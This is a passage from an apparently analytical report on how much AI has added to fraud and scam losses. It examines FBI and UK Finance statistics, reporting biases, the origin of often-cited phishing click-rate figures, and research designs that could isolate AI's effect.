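| US confidence and romance | 17,823 | 23,159 | +30% | +42% |
| US investment | 39,570 | 72,984 | +84% | +89% |
| US government impersonation | 14,190 | 32,424 | +128% | +102% |
| US phishing and spoofing | 298,878 | 191,561 | −36% | +1,052% |
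| UK romance | 4,160 | 6,335 | +52% | +7% |
| UK investment | 10,226 | 14,893 | +46% | +105% |

An evaluator could find support in this table for almost any view of AI by choosing the right row. The starting year matters too. UK investment losses have doubled since 2023 but are only 29% higher than in 2021, before ChatGPT's release.

The phishing row probably reflects a change in the complaints rather than in phishing. Between 2023 and 2025, phishing complaints from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 to 48,064, while complaints from everyone else halved. Phishers are unlikely to have changed their targets that much in two years, so the FBI may have changed how it collects or sorts these complaints, or different people may have started filing them. The FBI also gives each complaint only one crime type, so a phishing email that leads to a fake invoice may count as business email compromise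 instead.

Victims probably never report most losses to the FBI. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) summarizes a Consumer Federation of America estimate of losses that is about seven times the FBI's total. If that estimate is right, victims report about 14% of losses. A rise in that share from 11% to 14% would by itself explain the 26% increase in recorded losses.

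The federation's estimate cannot show whether reporting changed, because it builds on the FBI's data. It grew by 25.8%, almost the same as the FBI's total. Its figure for AI-enabled fraud is $6.3 billion, about seven times the $893 million in the FBI's AI-related complaints. beSpacific describes the $893 million as an additional loss, but the FBI applies the "AI related" label to complaints that already have a crime type, so adding it to the total would count the same money twice.

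UK Finance records a loss when a bank confirms the fraud, which can be years after an investment or romance scam began. Some of the 2025 growth in recorded losses may therefore come from scams that began when AI models were much weaker.

Rule changes can also affect the figures. Since October 2024, UK payment companies have had to reimburse most victims of authorized push payment fraud. This gives banks a reason to prevent scams but also gives victims a reason to report them. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) describes an independent report that credits the regulator's policies with reducing losses in their first year. UK Finance's total still rose, perhaps partly because it includes payments to foreign accounts, which the reimbursement rules do not cover.

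### If AI had doubled successful attacks

Business email compromise is a good category for a consistency check because it is targeted, depends on convincing messages, and often causes losses too large for a company to overlook. If AI had doubled the number of successful attacks since 2023 and nothing else had changed, the FBI would have received about 43,000 complaints in 2025, but it received 24,768.

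AI could still have doubled successful attacks if other changes lowered the number of recorded cases. Since recorded cases rose by a factor of 1.15, the combined effect of those changes, B × r, would have to be 1.15/2, or about 0.58. For example, better defenses might have stopped 24% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, while the share of victims who reported fell by 24%.

Better defenses are a plausible explanation. In the UK, losses to CEO fraud, in which a criminal poses as a senior manager, were the lowest since 2021, and losses to fake invoices were the lowest since 2020. UK Finance attributes this to investment in prevention and customer education. A large fall in reporting seems less likely because complaints to the FBI rose in most other categories, although companies may report fraud differently from individuals.

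An evaluator can turn these judgments into a range for A. Suppose B and r are each equally likely to be above or below 1, with a 95% range from 0.8 to 1.25. The earlier formula for combining uncertain factors then gives a range for A from 0.84 to 1.58. AI might have reduced successful attacks by as much as 16% or increased them by as much as 58%, but a doubling would be unlikely. If the ranges for B and r are wider, from 0.67 to 1.5, the range for A widens to 0.65 to 2.04, which just includes a doubling.

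The check is more useful for ruling out very large estimates. The earlier Monte Carlo example, which was partly invented, gave a central estimate that AI multiplies harm by 4.3. Recorded losses from business email compromise rose by only 3%. If every attacker in this category had started using AI after 2023 and gained that much, other changes would have had to keep about three-quarters of the expected losses out of the records. Some attackers were probably already using AI in 2023, so the comparison also misses any harm AI had added by then.

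Government impersonation passes the same check, since US complaints more than doubled, but this doesn't show that AI was responsible. Scammers in the US and the UK could use the same models, yet UK losses to criminals posing as banks or the police were the lowest since 2020. Something specific to the US, such as a few very active gangs or a change in reporting, may explain more of the rise than AI does. Better UK defenses could also explain part of the difference.

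Investment fraud rose sharply in both countries, which fits an AI explanation better. The rise could also come from the spread of cryptocurrency or of fraudulent advertising on social media, which UK Finance names as a driver of these scams.

A single gang can also affect the totals. APWG reports that its member Fortra observed an 88% rise in wire-transfer attacks in the second quarter of 2026, and that one group, Scripted Sparrow, caused much of the increase. The group sends fake invoices for executive coaching and controls a large network of mule accounts. An evaluator who saw only the 88% figure might attribute the rise to an AI model released that spring.

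### Who wrote the message

Fraud records rarely show whether a scammer used AI. The FBI labels a complaint "AI related" if it mentions AI at all, so iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* overstates the evidence by calling $632 million of investment losses "confirmed" AI-assisted fraud.

In 2025, victims mentioned AI in only 2.7% of romance-scam complaints and 0.5% of business email compromise complaints. Yet all 34 romance-baiting insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI said they used ChatGPT every day. Those insiders are not a random sample of scammers, but the difference suggests that victims' reports miss most AI use.

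The FBI recorded $632 million in AI-related losses from investment fraud, out of more than $8 billion in total. It says the gap shows that many victims do not realize how much AI may be involved. That may be true, but the same gap would appear if most of the scammers had not used AI. UK Finance (2026) says that criminals are using AI to drive a surge in authorized fraud, but its loss figures do not separate scams that used AI from those that did not.

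### What companies can see

AI companies, email providers and banks each see a different part of a scam.

| Organization | Usually visible | Usually not visible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | What people ask their models to do | Messages sent through other services, use of rival models, payments by victims |
| Microsoft and Google | Emails that reach their services, and use of their own AI models | Whether another company's model wrote an email, payments by victims |
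| Banks | Payments, refunds and accounts that receive stolen money | The full conversation and who or what wrote it |

Anthropic's 2025 threat reports, as Jackson and colleagues summarize them, describe criminals using AI across the whole fraud supply chain. In one case, someone with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent in an extortion campaign against 17 organizations in a month. The case is evidence that AI can let less skilled people attempt more serious crimes, although it involved hacking and extortion rather than targeted deception. A collection of such cases cannot show how common they are or what the criminals would have done without the model.

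Microsoft has much better data on volume. In the second quarter of 2026, it observed an automated business email compromise campaign that reached more than 67,000 users at 42,000 organizations in under three hours. That averages 1.6 people per organization, so a warning from one employee would have protected very few colleagues. But the campaign may not have involved a language model, since ordinary software can send a template to a long list. The third-quarter edition of Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) reports a sharp rise in email phishing at the end of September, which may not involve language models either.

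Microsoft and Google could check how often phishing emails caught by their filters match text written by their own models. This would give a minimum for the share of phishing written with those models, because it would miss messages that were edited afterward. The check would require strict privacy protections, and it would not measure how much AI adds to the harm.

### Where the 54% and 12% figures come from

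A 2025 Microsoft report is often cited for the claim that AI-written phishing emails get a 54% click rate, compared with 12% for ordinary ones. These figures almost certainly come from the 101-person experiment by Heiding and colleagues, not from the huge number of emails Microsoft scans, because they match the experiment's results exactly.

The 12% is the click rate for the control group's spam email. Calling it the rate for "manmade" emails leaves out the human experts, who matched the AI. The comparison with spam is also imprecise, because each group had only 26 people. The 95% interval for the ratio of the AI click rate to the spam click rate runs from about 1.5 to 14. An evaluator who treats the Microsoft report and the experiment as separate sources would count the same 52 people twice and become too confident in the result.

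### Data that could isolate AI's effect

To separate AI's effect from those of other causes, an evaluator needs to compare similar groups of victims or attackers that AI affected at different times or to different degrees. For example, the groups could be victims who speak different languages. Criminals who speak no Finnish could not easily write to Finnish victims until models became fluent in Finnish, but many of them could already write in English.

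Suppose, using invented numbers, that confirmed scam cases in Finnish rise from 200 to 330 a year after a fluent model appears, while English-language cases rise from 10,000 to 11,000. Finnish cases grew by a factor of 1.65 and English ones by 1.10. If Finnish cases would otherwise have grown at the same rate as English ones, to 220, the model multiplied them by 1.65/1.10 = 1.5, adding 110 cases. Researchers call this method difference-in-differences.

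The comparison understates the model's effect if the model also helped scammers write in English, and overstates the total number of extra cases if scammers moved from English-speaking victims to Finnish ones. An evaluator should check that the two series moved together before the model appeared. They should also repeat the comparison in many languages, because one new gang could account for all 110 cases.

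Existing regional figures are too coarse for this check. Poireault (2026), in *Phishing Rises Three Times Faster in Europe Than Globally*, reports that the security company Proofpoint's phishing detections rose 4.5-fold in Europe in a year, compared with 1.5-fold worldwide. Better translation could be part of the reason, but so could a change in Proofpoint's customers or detection methods. The figures also don't separate English from other languages, because Europe includes English-speaking countries and the worldwide figure includes Europe. Separate figures for each language, from the same customers throughout, would be much more informative.

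Differences in access to AI could also help check the estimate, but the evaluator has to use the attackers' location rather than the victims', because blocking a chatbot in Finland would do little to stop a gang in another country from using it to write to Finns. The evaluator could follow gangs in places that gained or lost access at different times, and check whether they used other models or hid their location.

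An evaluator could use records seized from scam centers to compare payments per hour of work across teams that adopted AI at different times. Police would need the chat logs, staff lists, working hours and payment ledgers from before and after each team started using it. The records would also need to include people who never paid, because a ledger of victims alone cannot show whether AI improved the success rate or just started more conversations. The centers that police raid may be larger or less careful than the rest, so the results may not apply to other centers.

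Banks could add the missing information about victims by recording the date of first contact, the channel and, with the victim's permission, the messages. The channel matters because most phishing experiments use email, but in UK Finance's data, which come from victims' reports, only 1% of authorized fraud cases and 7% of losses started with email. Online sources such as social media account for 66% of cases.

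Researchers could estimate how often AI-written scam messages succeed relative to human-written ones if they had a comparable sample of messages that did not lead to a loss. Suppose AI wrote half of all the scam messages people received but only 40% of those that led to a loss. The odds that a successful message was AI-written would be 40/60, compared with 50/50 for all messages, so an AI-written message would be two-thirds as likely to succeed as a human-written one. If attackers sent as many human-written messages as they did before they used AI, all the AI-written messages would be additional, and AI would have increased the number of victims by two-thirds despite being less persuasive. To do this with real data, researchers would need reliable evidence of who wrote each message, and they would need to know how many human-written messages attackers sent before they used AI.
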